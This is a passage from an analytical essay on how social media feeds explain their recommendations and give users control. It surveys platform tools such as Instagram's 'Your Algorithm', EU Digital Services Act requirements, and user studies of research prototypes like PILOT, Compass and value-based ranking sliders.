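The panel shows users a list of topics that Instagram's system has compiled from their activity in the app. They can delete a topic, add one, or name something they want to see less of, and Instagram then adjusts its recommendations. This comes close to what Storms and colleagues' workshop participants asked for, which was to see their profile and correct it. But the participants also wanted to know how the platform had arrived at the profile, and the list doesn't show that "car crashes" came from three videos Ines watched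 in March.

In a June 2026 post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explained why the company hadn't done this earlier. Ranking systems represent each post as an embedding, a set of coordinates on a kind of map where similar things lie close together. A photo of an actor's outfit, for example, sits near a video about menswear by the actor's stylist. For years the system had only these coordinates. Large language models can now describe a cluster of posts in words, such as "men's fashion", and the user can respond to those words. Mosseri also conceded that following accounts had "quietly stopped working" as a way to shape a feed once recommendations took over.

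On this account, a second model writes the topic name to describe a region on the map after the ranking system has run, so the name can be slightly wrong. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" to the list and was surprised by how quickly Reels responded, but the first clip, tagged "snowboarding", showed freestyle skiing. That error hardly matters to someone who likes winter sports, but it would matter a good deal to Ines if the system filed crash videos under "cars", because deleting that topic might also remove the restoration videos she enjoys.

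The panel also limits what users can ask for. When the reporter asked to see less of "ads", the panel showed an error message and a suggestion to try another topic. It accepted "sponsored content" and "AI", though the reporter suspected that "AI" would reduce videos about AI rather than videos made with it.

Users have to find the panel before they can use it. *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes trials in which users could open the panel by dragging down the home screen or from between two reels. These changes would reduce the number of steps that Guo and Wei measured, though Mosseri said that some of the ideas "might not work".

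### Asking in words

In February 2026, Threads, Meta's text-based network, introduced "Dear Algo", which lets users request changes to their feeds by publishing a post such as "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts". The request is public, which is awkward for someone who wants fewer posts about dieting or divorce. In June, Threads added "Your Algo", which lets users make these requests privately. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution* (2026), a reprinted TechCrunch article, reports that users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days.

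"Your Algo" states how long a request lasts, which most of the cues that Guo and Wei collected do not. But the durations are short, so Ines would have to renew her request about once a week to keep crash posts away. That suits someone avoiding spoilers for a football match much better than someone who has been in a crash.

Hutchinson (2026) reported in October, in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, that Facebook users can both edit a list of interests and type what they want into a chatbot prompt. The tool covers the main feed and Reels, and Facebook said the system would respond immediately. After someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", Facebook may now ask what they liked or disliked. That should help, because the old button treated every reason for pressing it alike.

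Meta's engineers published more detail in November. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* that a topic a user adds gets extra weight for a limited period. People tend to feel in control when a change is immediate and visible, and Facebook's design provides that. But a user who checks the feed that evening will see the boost at its strongest and may overestimate how much of it will remain a month later. If the feed then drifts back, they might reasonably suspect that the setting never worked.

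| Tool | What users see | What they can change | What the company says about the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram "Your Algorithm" | Topics the system thinks they like | Add or remove topics, or ask for less of one | Recommendations will adapt |
| Threads "Your Algo" | A private request | More or less of a topic | It lasts one, three or seven days |
| Facebook "Your Algorithm" | Topics drawn from their activity | Add, remove or describe interests in words | Immediate, with extra weight for added topics for a limited period |
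| TikTok "Manage Topics" | Sliders for broad subjects | How much of each subject to see | More or less of that subject |

None of these launches came with evidence that the feed changes as users intend over weeks. Showing this would require comparing the account's feed with that of an unchanged copy. The tools respond to what users asked for in interviews, so they should be popular, but it is still unclear how much control they give.

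### Rules and hints

*User Control*, a list Meta updated in March 2026, shows how many kinds of control users of its apps now have to tell apart. Some work as rules. People can switch to a feed of the accounts they follow, newest first, or restrict it to a few favourites. They can also hide posts containing particular words or "snooze" suggested posts for 30 days, the only feed control on the list with a stated duration.

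Other controls are closer to hints. "Interested" and "Not interested" give feedback that the recommendation systems "take into account". Pressing the X on a Facebook post hides that post, which is a rule, and also trains the system to show fewer like it, which is a hint. Because the post vanishes, a user could easily assume that seeing fewer similar posts is equally certain.

Even rules can miss posts that a user wants to hide. Meta suggests that a vegetarian could hide suggested posts with words like "steak" in their captions or hashtags. A video of a steak with the caption "Sunday dinner" would presumably still get through.

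TikTok offers a similar mixture. In "Manage Topics", introduced in 2024, users move a slider for subjects such as sport, travel or current affairs, and an information button lists what each subject includes. "Creative arts", for example, covers painting, drawing, graphic design and art tutorials. Ines would have trouble with these topics, because crash videos might count as current affairs, humour or neither. The keyword filters would suit her better. In 2025 TikTok extended them to related words, so a user who filters out "remodeling" also filters out "renovation". This catches more of what she wants to avoid, but she can no longer be sure which videos she will lose.

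People mainly control their YouTube feed by editing their watch history. They can delete individual videos from it or pause it. They can also press "Not interested" on a recommendation, or "Don't recommend channel" to reject a source outright. Since 2023, users who turn their history off and have little earlier history see no recommended videos on the home page. The effect is clear, but it is drastic for somebody who only wanted fewer crash videos. Earlier audits of the YouTube and TikTok feedback buttons produced very different results, so users can't reliably judge a button's strength from its name.

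### What X's code can teach a user

In 2026, X published ranking code and, later, weights. This release contains more about ranking than any label in the other apps, but it does not count as a cue because Guo and Wei left developer documentation out of their collection.

A user who reads the reported weights can learn that a reply counts for about ten times as much as a like, so a 5% chance that someone will reply adds as much to a post's score as a 50% chance that they will like it. Copying a post's link counts for about 40 times as much as a like, so someone who copies the link to an infuriating post to complain about it to a friend is taking one of the most heavily weighted actions. Someone who knew how X treats muted words would mute a word before trying "Not interested".

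But the published code doesn't include the model's predictions about Ines, and a reader can't confirm that it is the version running that day.

The release partly serves two of the four functions, legibility and verifiability. It makes the system legible to people who read code, or who read articles by people who do, and it lets outsiders such as journalists check some claims, for example that replies count for more than likes. It gives users no new control and no new way to complain. Ananny and Crawford's warning about seeing without power fits this case closely.

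### What happens when users go looking

Users have to see an explanation for it to inform them. Oeldorf-Hirsch and colleagues asked 515 American respondents to look for cues in their own feeds and send in screenshots or descriptions. Most of the cues referred to the user's own activity, activity by other people in their network, or a post being sponsored.

These causes mostly lie with users, so someone who sees only this kind of cue learns little about the company's choices. Because respondents sent in the cues they found, the results also leave out any that were too well hidden to find.

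The best study of how people find settings is an older one, *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (2020). Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues catalogued 481 settings on major social media and search sites in 2018, including 120 on Facebook. They then gave 75 people a list of 35 Facebook settings, 24 real and 11 invented, and asked which ones existed. People got 23 right on average, compared with the 24 they would have got by saying that every setting existed.

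By a stricter measure that accounts for that kind of guessing, 38 of the 75 did no better than chance. Many doubted that Facebook let them adjust the data behind its ads, though it did. People who spent more time on Facebook were more confident in their answers, but no more accurate.

Hsu and colleagues also asked 36 people to find six settings in their own Facebook accounts. All 35 whose explanations they could analyse looked in at least one wrong place. Many who wanted to turn off birthday notifications clicked on "Events", which makes sense because a birthday is a kind of event. Ten people who were asked to permanently delete an account chose "deactivate", which is temporary, and eight of them believed they had succeeded. Facebook introduced a new notifications page partway through the study. Finding how to silence message sounds took an average of 34 seconds on the old page and 73 on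 the new one.

Yet when the researchers walked people through the settings, 33 of 35 changed at least one. Eight people wrongly thought that turning off ad personalisation, or removing advertisers or interests, would mean fewer ads. Some were surprised by their own past choices, including one who found their mother on the list of people they had unfollowed.

The participants were volunteers from two American areas, and Facebook has redesigned its menus since. The 33 of 35 figure also reflects what people do when a researcher is beside them, opening each page. Social Media Today has argued, without giving data, that people want such options mainly for reassurance and seldom use them. Both could be true, because people may be willing to change a setting in front of them but unwilling to go and find it. If so, the number of steps to a control matters as much as its design.

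### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act sets the most detailed legal requirements for feeds. Article 27 requires online platforms, except small ones, to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. Platforms must identify the most significant criteria, give the reasons for their relative importance, and list any options users have to change the main parameters. If there are several options, platforms must let users switch between them directly from the part of the interface where content is ranked.

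Article 38 also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like someone's interests or behaviour.

For posts A and B, a platform could probably satisfy Article 27 by stating that a likely share counts for more than a likely like, and why. It wouldn't have to disclose the numbers 10 and 1, let alone the 5% chance that one user will share B. This duty to give reasons is close to what Vredenburgh asked for. But putting the reasons in the terms and conditions is less helpful, because those are among the documents that took Guo and Wei five steps to reach. For adverts, Article 26 requires the equivalent information to be accessible from the ad itself. That difference may be one reason why cues about ads are more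 often visible, though Guo and Wei did not test it.

The Act also requires a platform that demotes a post for breaking its rules to give the poster a reason and a way to complain. It gives no such right to a viewer who thinks the platform has ranked a post too high. Similarly, Guo and Wei found that appeals cluster around moderation and are nearly absent from recommendations.

A feed without profiling isn't necessarily chronological. TikTok's version for European users shows videos that are popular where they live and around the world. If Ines gets crash videos because they are popular in her town, she could see just as many after turning off personalisation. In *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Meta tells people who want to discover non-personalised content to use the search feature in the Feeds tab, so they have to know what to search for.

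Courts have helped enforce these two articles. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group. Facebook and Instagram had been returning users who chose a non-profiled feed to the profiled one, for instance when they reopened the app. The court ordered Meta to make the choice last for users in the Netherlands or face penalties of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. Hsu and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that people in an earlier study who sorted their Facebook feeds by date had not realised that the setting switched itself back.

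The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, has mostly pursued other parts of the Act. Its €120 million fine on X in December 2025 concerned X's paid verification badges, its ad library and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it widened a separate investigation into the risks of X's recommender system to cover the move to a system based on Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company. The following month it reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design, including its highly personalised recommendations, was addictive and broke the Act. Both cases concern whether a platform has dealt with the risks its feed creates, rather than whether users can understand the feed.

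The Commission has dealt more directly with how shopping sites explain their recommender systems. AliExpress made binding commitments on this in June 2025, and in February 2026 the Commission opened a case against Shein that also covered it.

### Why platforms stop where they do

Companies usually give three reasons for not explaining more: people would game the system, competitors would copy it, and it is too complicated to explain.

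The worry about gaming is reasonable. When Twitter first published code in 2023, it withheld parts whose release, it said, would weaken its defences against bad actors. The trade article that reported X's weights in 2026 presented them as posting strategies, and anyone who learns that a copied link is worth 40 likes has a motive to ask followers to copy links. A 2019 European regulation on how platforms treat business customers requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their rankings, but exempts information that would let people deceive consumers by manipulating search results. It also preserves trade secret protection.

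Preventing gaming and protecting trade secrets are not good reasons to keep users' own information from them. If Ines learns that her feed lists car crashes as one of her interests, a spammer gains nothing and a rival company gains very little.

Mosseri emphasised complexity as the reason users lack control, writing, "You can't have agency over a system that lacks an interface you understand." Language models have weakened this excuse by naming clusters of content, but a readable label for a cluster still doesn't explain why a particular video appeared.

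Companies also have a commercial incentive to limit user control, which they have less reason to publicize. Social Media Today pointed out that recommendations keep people scrolling, so letting users interfere with them could reduce the time they spend. But Mosseri argues that giving people more say is good for Instagram's business. Who is right probably depends on what users ask for. Showing more baseball to someone who asks for it benefits both the user and the company, but granting a user's request for a duller feed, meant to help them spend less time on it, would hurt the company's business.

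None of the three usual reasons explains why so few controls come with an explanation of what they do. Threads can tell its users that a request lasts seven days, and Facebook could tell users in the panel how long it will favour a new topic. That fact is simple and of little use to spammers, and Facebook's engineers must already know it.

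## Which designs would give users both understanding and control?

Researchers have built and tested feeds that pair an explanation with something the user can change. The most promising ones let people say which part of a post they object to, or what they want instead, and then change the feed immediately. But most tests lasted about an hour, and the longest ran for ten days.

The designs differ mainly in what the user works with. In the table, a user sees post B at the top of their feed, above post A. Each row gives an invented example of what one kind of design might show the user and let them change.

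| What the user handles | What they might learn about B | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| One post | Its topic matches posts they have shared | Ask for less of that topic, or of that author |
| Their profile | "Parking disputes" is on their list of interests | Delete the interest |
| The ranking weights | A share counts for ten times as much as a like | Lower the share weight |
| The values a feed favours | B is about order and safety, A is about caring | Favour caring |
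| A request in their own words | The rules that software has drawn from "less arguing" | Reject a rule or reword the request |
| The whole algorithm | This feed rewards sharing | Switch to a feed that doesn't |

Some of these changes affect many more posts than others. Deleting an interest in parking disputes would not change the ranking of arguments about schools, but lowering the share weight would push down every post the user seemed likely to share, including ones they wanted to see.

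### Explaining one post

*PILOT* describes a modified app for Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers build feeds for its users. Users choose where the posts in their feed come from, write filters and set weights. The app then scores each post by its age and any of the user's weights that match it. Because the app doesn't predict the user's behaviour, it can accurately explain a post's score, whereas nobody can fully explain why a predictive model gave a post a 5% chance of being shared. The process is still partly opaque because a language model classifies posts by topic.

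Ten people compared three versions of the app. The simplest had four preference buttons on each post that worked much like "see more" and "see less". Eight of the ten judged at least one post for something other than its topic, which the buttons could not record. One person marked down posts in a language they couldn't read, and the app recorded a dislike of art and design.

The most complete design put clickable topics and keywords inside each post. One post was labeled both "Elon Musk" and "podcasts", and its reader wanted more of one and less of the other. These labels let a user click on "parking" without changing their preference for the author, or do the reverse. Participants gained more from these small labels than from the larger settings panels.

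The same version explained why each post had appeared. Six people rejected numerical detail while they were reading, and five said they would open an explanation only if something looked wrong. They were more interested in summaries of the whole feed, such as how many posts their filters were hiding. Two people noticed that the explanations did not cover what would happen if they changed a rule.

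### Adjusting a profile or its weights

Instagram already shows people a list of interests they can edit. The mock-up by Wu and colleagues also let people adjust the data behind their recommendations, with sliders for demographics, searches, behaviour such as likes and viewing time, stated interests, and friends' activity. Another setting controlled whether recent or older behaviour counted for more. An icon on each video showed which kind of data had contributed most, and roughly how much. Someone who turned up the slider for their own behaviour should see more behaviour icons in their feed, so they could tell that the slider was working. On B, the icon would show that the user's behaviour had contributed most, but it wouldn't identify the posts they had shared.

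On a five-point scale, the 19 participants rated the transparency of existing services at 2.95 on average and that of the mock-up at 4.63. Perceived control rose by about as much, from 2.77 to 4.51. Both gains come from a weak comparison. For the first rating, participants had to average their memories of every recommender they used, from shopping sites to news apps, including recommendations that had annoyed them. For the second, they rated a clickable mock-up that a researcher had just walked them through. The mock-up had no working recommender, so it could not recommend anything bad or fail to follow a slider setting. Between the two ratings, the researcher had also asked about their concerns with existing services. Nine of the 19 had studied or worked on related subjects and may have seen the point of the new features more readily than most people would.

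The participants' comments are more informative than their scores. Several liked the setting for the age of data because their interests change, and one thought it could stop an occasional click from counting too much. Two felt uneasy seeing themselves broken down into categories of data. One said that having so many controls made her think less about companies selling her data and more about how to adjust her feed. Good controls over a feed could distract people from a privacy problem they don't address.

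For *Designing for the Better by Taking Users into Account* (2019), Jaron Harambam and colleagues showed a prototype news recommender to 21 Dutch news readers in four focus groups. Readers could control the input (what the system knows about them), the process (how it chooses articles), and the output (the list it produces). They particularly valued an understandable profile, with their reading history and adjustable preferences, and some influence over the algorithm. The controls appealed most when they served the reader's own goals, though some readers doubted that the controls would have any effect.

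How long a control's effect lasts also depends on the stage it changes. Hiding B changes only the output, so a similar post may appear tomorrow. Removing old shares from the history changes the input and may lower the model's estimate for every similar post, while lowering the share weight changes the process.

Weights are hard to set because people don't know what the numbers mean. In an earlier study for *PILOT*, seven people built feeds with filters and weights. They treated filters as expressing certainty and weights as expressing degree. Some changed weights one point at a time, while others tried extreme values to see what would happen. In the later study, one person complained that the app left calibration to them and that the result was "very, very random". Another, using a version without weights, missed them because pressing plus or minus was easier than thinking of the right word.

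A user who wants A above B would have trouble calibrating the share weight. Cutting it from 10 to 7 is not quite enough to change the order, so they might conclude that the setting does nothing. A breakdown of the two scores would show them how close they came.

### Choosing the values a feed favours

A user could also say which values they want a feed to express. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, including caring, tradition, achievement and novelty. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other.

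A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1. The software multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results, without considering how likely the post is to be shared. Suppose post A scores 5 for caring, post B scores 4 for societal security, and both score 0 on every other value. If the user sets caring to 0.5 and societal security to 1, A gets 2.5 and B gets 4, so B ranks first. If they lower societal security to 0.5, B falls to 2 and A ranks first.

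The user can follow this arithmetic but has to trust the model's scores. The researchers checked the model against human ratings of 4,562 posts. Its scores were 0.95 points away from the average human rating, slightly closer than an individual rater's, which were 1.07 points away. But an error of one point on either post would eliminate A's lead.

In March 2025, 141 Americans let researchers collect posts from their X feeds and filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then completed four trials, each showing two unlabelled feeds of 20 posts side by side. One was in X's order, and software had ranked the other by a single value that the person held strongly. Participants correctly picked the feed that reflected that value more in 76.1% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Just over a third were right in all four trials, while only one in 16 would be by chance.

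Some values were much easier to recognise than others. People were right about 90% of the time for caring and 62% for independence of action. For "respect", which meant avoiding upsetting others, they did no better than guessing, though only 17 trials tested it.

In the second experiment, in July 2025, 250 people adjusted the sliders while watching their own feed change. They then saw two feeds of new posts and had to pick the one that used their settings. Those who had moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had moved more than one were right 61.5%. If we assume that people either recognised their feed or guessed, they recognised it in about 45% of trials after moving one slider and 23% after moving several.

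Asking people to pick out their feed from an unlabelled pair is a better test than asking whether they feel in control, because a placebo slider can't help them do it. Results were similar for participants who saw a random shuffle in place of X's feed, so people were not simply recognising X's usual order.

People may recognise a feed without wanting to read it, however. The researchers also found almost no correlation between the order of X's feeds and that of the feeds people made with sliders, and took this to mean that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also have almost no correlation with X's order, so the finding shows that the sliders changed the feeds a great deal, not that people were better off.

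### How many controls can people handle?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues varied how many value sliders people could move, from one to five or all 19. They expected recognition might get steadily worse with each extra slider, but that decline was small and could have been due to chance. Recognition dropped clearly between one slider and more than one, then levelled off. They found this drop in an analysis they had not planned in advance, so it needs repeating.

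People did not report significantly more effort when they had more sliders. Some with only a few wanted more, and some with all 19 found the choice overwhelming. Someone who moves six sliders may therefore lose track of what the feed is doing without finding the task harder, and a designer who relied on complaints about effort would miss this.

The ten people in *PILOT* also did not generally find more controls more tiring. Four rated a version with fewer controls as more demanding than one with more. They minded being unsure of the result and having to fix it more than the time it took. One spent longer on the fullest version but felt it took less effort because they could be so specific.

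Trust followed a similar pattern. Eight of the ten trusted the simplest version to interpret them correctly, six trusted the middle one and nine the fullest. The middle version listed people's rules without showing how they had changed the feed. The fullest version showed the effects and let people undo changes, which may be why it did best. The sample was small, and everyone tried the simplest version first.

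Interruptions did increase. One person said the controls interfered with reading in the simplest version, three in the middle one and five in the fullest. Another problem, which the researchers call preference debt, appears later. Quick reactions pile up as stored rules, the rules stop matching what the user wants, and somebody has to clear them out. One participant expected to mess up their own feed with the quick buttons and to open the list of rules every couple of days to repair it.

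These results don't establish how many controls a feed should have. People seem able to use several if they can see what each one has done. Most of the ten participants wanted quick buttons to use while reading and a fuller panel for occasional maintenance.

### Asking in ordinary language

People who can make requests such as "less arguing" don't have to think in keywords and weights. In the app that *PILOT* describes, a language model turned each request into proposed rules, which the user could accept or reject before anything changed, so misunderstandings were easy to spot. Someone who asked for academic papers got a rule for the keyword "academic". They had meant a kind of source, and objected that the software had only rephrased their request.

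Bonsai, another Bluesky tool, turns a request into a visible process for finding, filtering and ranking posts. Its users valued the transparency but found that building a feed took more work than they were used to.

A blank box also works only if people know what to ask for. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, argue that many don't, because people rarely foresee the awkward cases until they meet them. Their chatbot interviews the user about the feed's purpose, then its topics, then what makes a post good or bad. One user who had asked for news of their community, for example, mentioned living in north-east Ohio only when the chatbot asked. A user annoyed by B might ask for "no arguments", and the chatbot could check whether that included a dispute about parking on their own street.

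The researchers tested this with 400 Americans. Everyone first described a feed they would like. Half then did the interview, while the other half got written instructions to think about the same topics and described the feed again. The software built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts, and participants compared their two unlabeled feeds.

| Second method | Preferred the new feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
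|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

The written instructions made little difference, so the interview questions themselves seem to have helped. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feeds from their first descriptions. The interview took longer than the written instructions, but people found it slightly less frustrating and no more mentally demanding.

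The gains are modest and come from one session. People may also have guessed which feed they had worked harder on. Participants often adopted the chatbot's suggestions, sometimes by copying them, so the interview may have shaped their preferences as well as drawing them out. Someone who picks "non-alarmist" from a list of examples controls the feed, but the list has influenced what they want.

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) tried an even easier way to start. They work at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese platform with its own recommendation feed. In a preliminary study, nine of 12 people said they wanted something different from their feed but couldn't describe it, including one who would open the search box and stare at it.

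The RED-REC system waits until someone has scrolled through about 20 posts and then describes what they have been seeing, such as "about 75% food and fashion". The user clicks on a suggestion, for example more travel or a surprise, and answers at most one more question. The system then replaces 20–30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes. The description gives users some understanding of their feed before they have to decide how to change it.

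The researchers compared RED-REC with a chatbot that waited for the user to speak. They gave each version to 14 people, on feeds the researchers had deliberately made repetitive. People with RED-REC looked at posts in an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for the other chatbot. The typical RED-REC user typed nothing. Only half of those with the waiting chatbot opened it in the first five minutes, and four of the seven who didn't said they hadn't known what to say.

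RED-REC users did not feel significantly more in control, though they felt more strongly that they were exploring actively. Part of the increase in categories came from the system mixing in new subjects as soon as anyone accepted a suggestion. The difference in how many people started a conversation is better evidence for the design.

### Choosing a whole algorithm

People who don't want to specify a feed themselves can pick a ready-made one. Harambam and colleagues offered recommender personae, characters that each stood for a way of choosing news. The Explorer looks for news from unfamiliar territory, and the Diplomat for news from the other side of an argument. Readers can learn from a persona what the algorithm is meant to do, which Luria's participants assumed they already knew. They learn little about why one article ranks above another.

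Wu and colleagues' mock-up similarly offered ready-made modes for focusing, relaxing or finding something fresh. When asked to keep only one feature, seven of the 19 participants chose these modes. Twelve liked that a mode saved them from constant adjustment, though one worried that people would stick to a favourite.

On Bluesky, people can do this with real feeds. The platform has tens of thousands of public custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, according to Popowski and colleagues. Tools such as SkyFeed let people build their own by combining sources and filters. Only a small fraction of people on such platforms build one, according to *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026), but subscribing takes far less work than building, so a few builders can serve many readers.

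How well subscribers understand a custom feed depends on its rule. They can fully understand a feed that shows the newest posts containing "astronomy". If a developer ranks posts with a trained model, subscribers know little more than they would on Instagram. In either case, they can compare two feeds. A user who saw B at the top of one and A at the top of the other would learn that somebody chose the order, even without learning about the share weight.

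Public feeds carry a risk that private settings don't. A feed can gather posts from people who expected only a small audience, and Popowski and colleagues warn that someone could use it to direct harassment at them. They suggest a privacy setting that would let people read an account normally but stop programs from collecting its posts.

### Can a design reach people who never open the settings?

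Barua and colleagues argue that people forget about settings outside the feed, even if they were keen to use them at first. So their browser extension, Compass, puts the controls inside YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed.

A user first names something to see more of or avoid, such as "scientific fun facts". The extension lists the kinds of video this might cover. While the user scrolls, it occasionally asks about a video it can't classify with confidence and revises the list based on the answer. If the user dislikes a video-game clip after watching several, a prompt offers to avoid such clips in future. Regular summaries show what the user has been watching and what the extension has done about it.

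When fewer than 6% of the videos over two days match something the user wants more of, Compass searches for matching videos in a background tab, then watches and likes them so that YouTube's recommender detects the interest. Because YouTube may respond slowly, the extension can also insert suitable videos directly. It removes videos the user wants to avoid before they appear.

Fifteen people tried it on their own computers over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions. Eight had the full version, while the other seven had to open a separate page to revise a preference or correct the feed.

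| | Compass | Separate settings page |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions to preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Videos matching what people wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Average rating of control over the feed | 5.28 | 4.19 |

The seven people with a separate page made only one revision in total, and one of them forgot that the extension existed. People using Compass made most of their revisions in the feed. For such a small study, this is strong support for putting controls in the feed, where people already are. The ratings also moved in the same direction as the feed, so perceived and actual control rose together.

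The reflection prompted by Compass may not have improved the feeds, though. The full version also steered YouTube automatically and often, and only it inserted videos. Both versions filtered out videos that people wanted to avoid, and the groups did not differ significantly on that measure. The full version's feeds matched people's wishes well from the first session and then stayed about level, whereas a benefit from repeated reflection might have grown over time. Separating the effects of reflection and automation would require a version with the automation but no prompts.

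Compass also gives people more control over YouTube's feed than understanding of it. Its notices explain what the extension has done. If a similar tool removed B, the user would know which of their preferences had caused the removal, but not why the platform had put B at the top. That may be enough for someone who only wants B to go away.

### Would more control make feeds narrower?

A feed based on what people say they like may give them too much of it. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, a sizeable share of the participants who preferred the feed from their first description found the interview feed repetitive. The chatbot could draw out more conditions than the available posts could meet. One Star Wars fan got fewer Star Wars posts after the interview, apparently because the extra preferences had diluted the main one.

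Similarly, in *PILOT*, six of the ten participants noticed a problem by reading their feed, and each time the feed had changed in the way they wanted, but too much. One had asked for a handful of food posts and got almost nothing else. Six people wanted more variety or balance but couldn't ask for it, because each control applied to a type of post rather than to the overall mix. One wanted the algorithm to ignore their preferences about 10% of the time.

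A slider for the mixture would meet that request. Wu and colleagues included one called "Adventure", which set the proportion of random videos in the feed, and it tied with the ready-made modes as the feature most people would keep. People were warier of "Disruption", which would show videos challenging their interests or beliefs, and wanted to choose its topics. They were reacting to a mock-up, so they did not watch the random videos.

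Measurements from working feeds are scarce. Barua and colleagues found no significant difference in variety between the two groups in their test, but 15 people are too few to rule one out. RED-REC widened what people looked at, but its designers had narrowed the feeds first. A control can therefore broaden a feed if its designers build it to.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest that a platform could stop people from turning a value up or down beyond what is common in the population, so that nobody could silence an opposing value completely. This might protect the range of views people see, but it would give them less control than the slider appears to offer. Unless the platform told users about the limit, the ends of the slider would be placebo controls.
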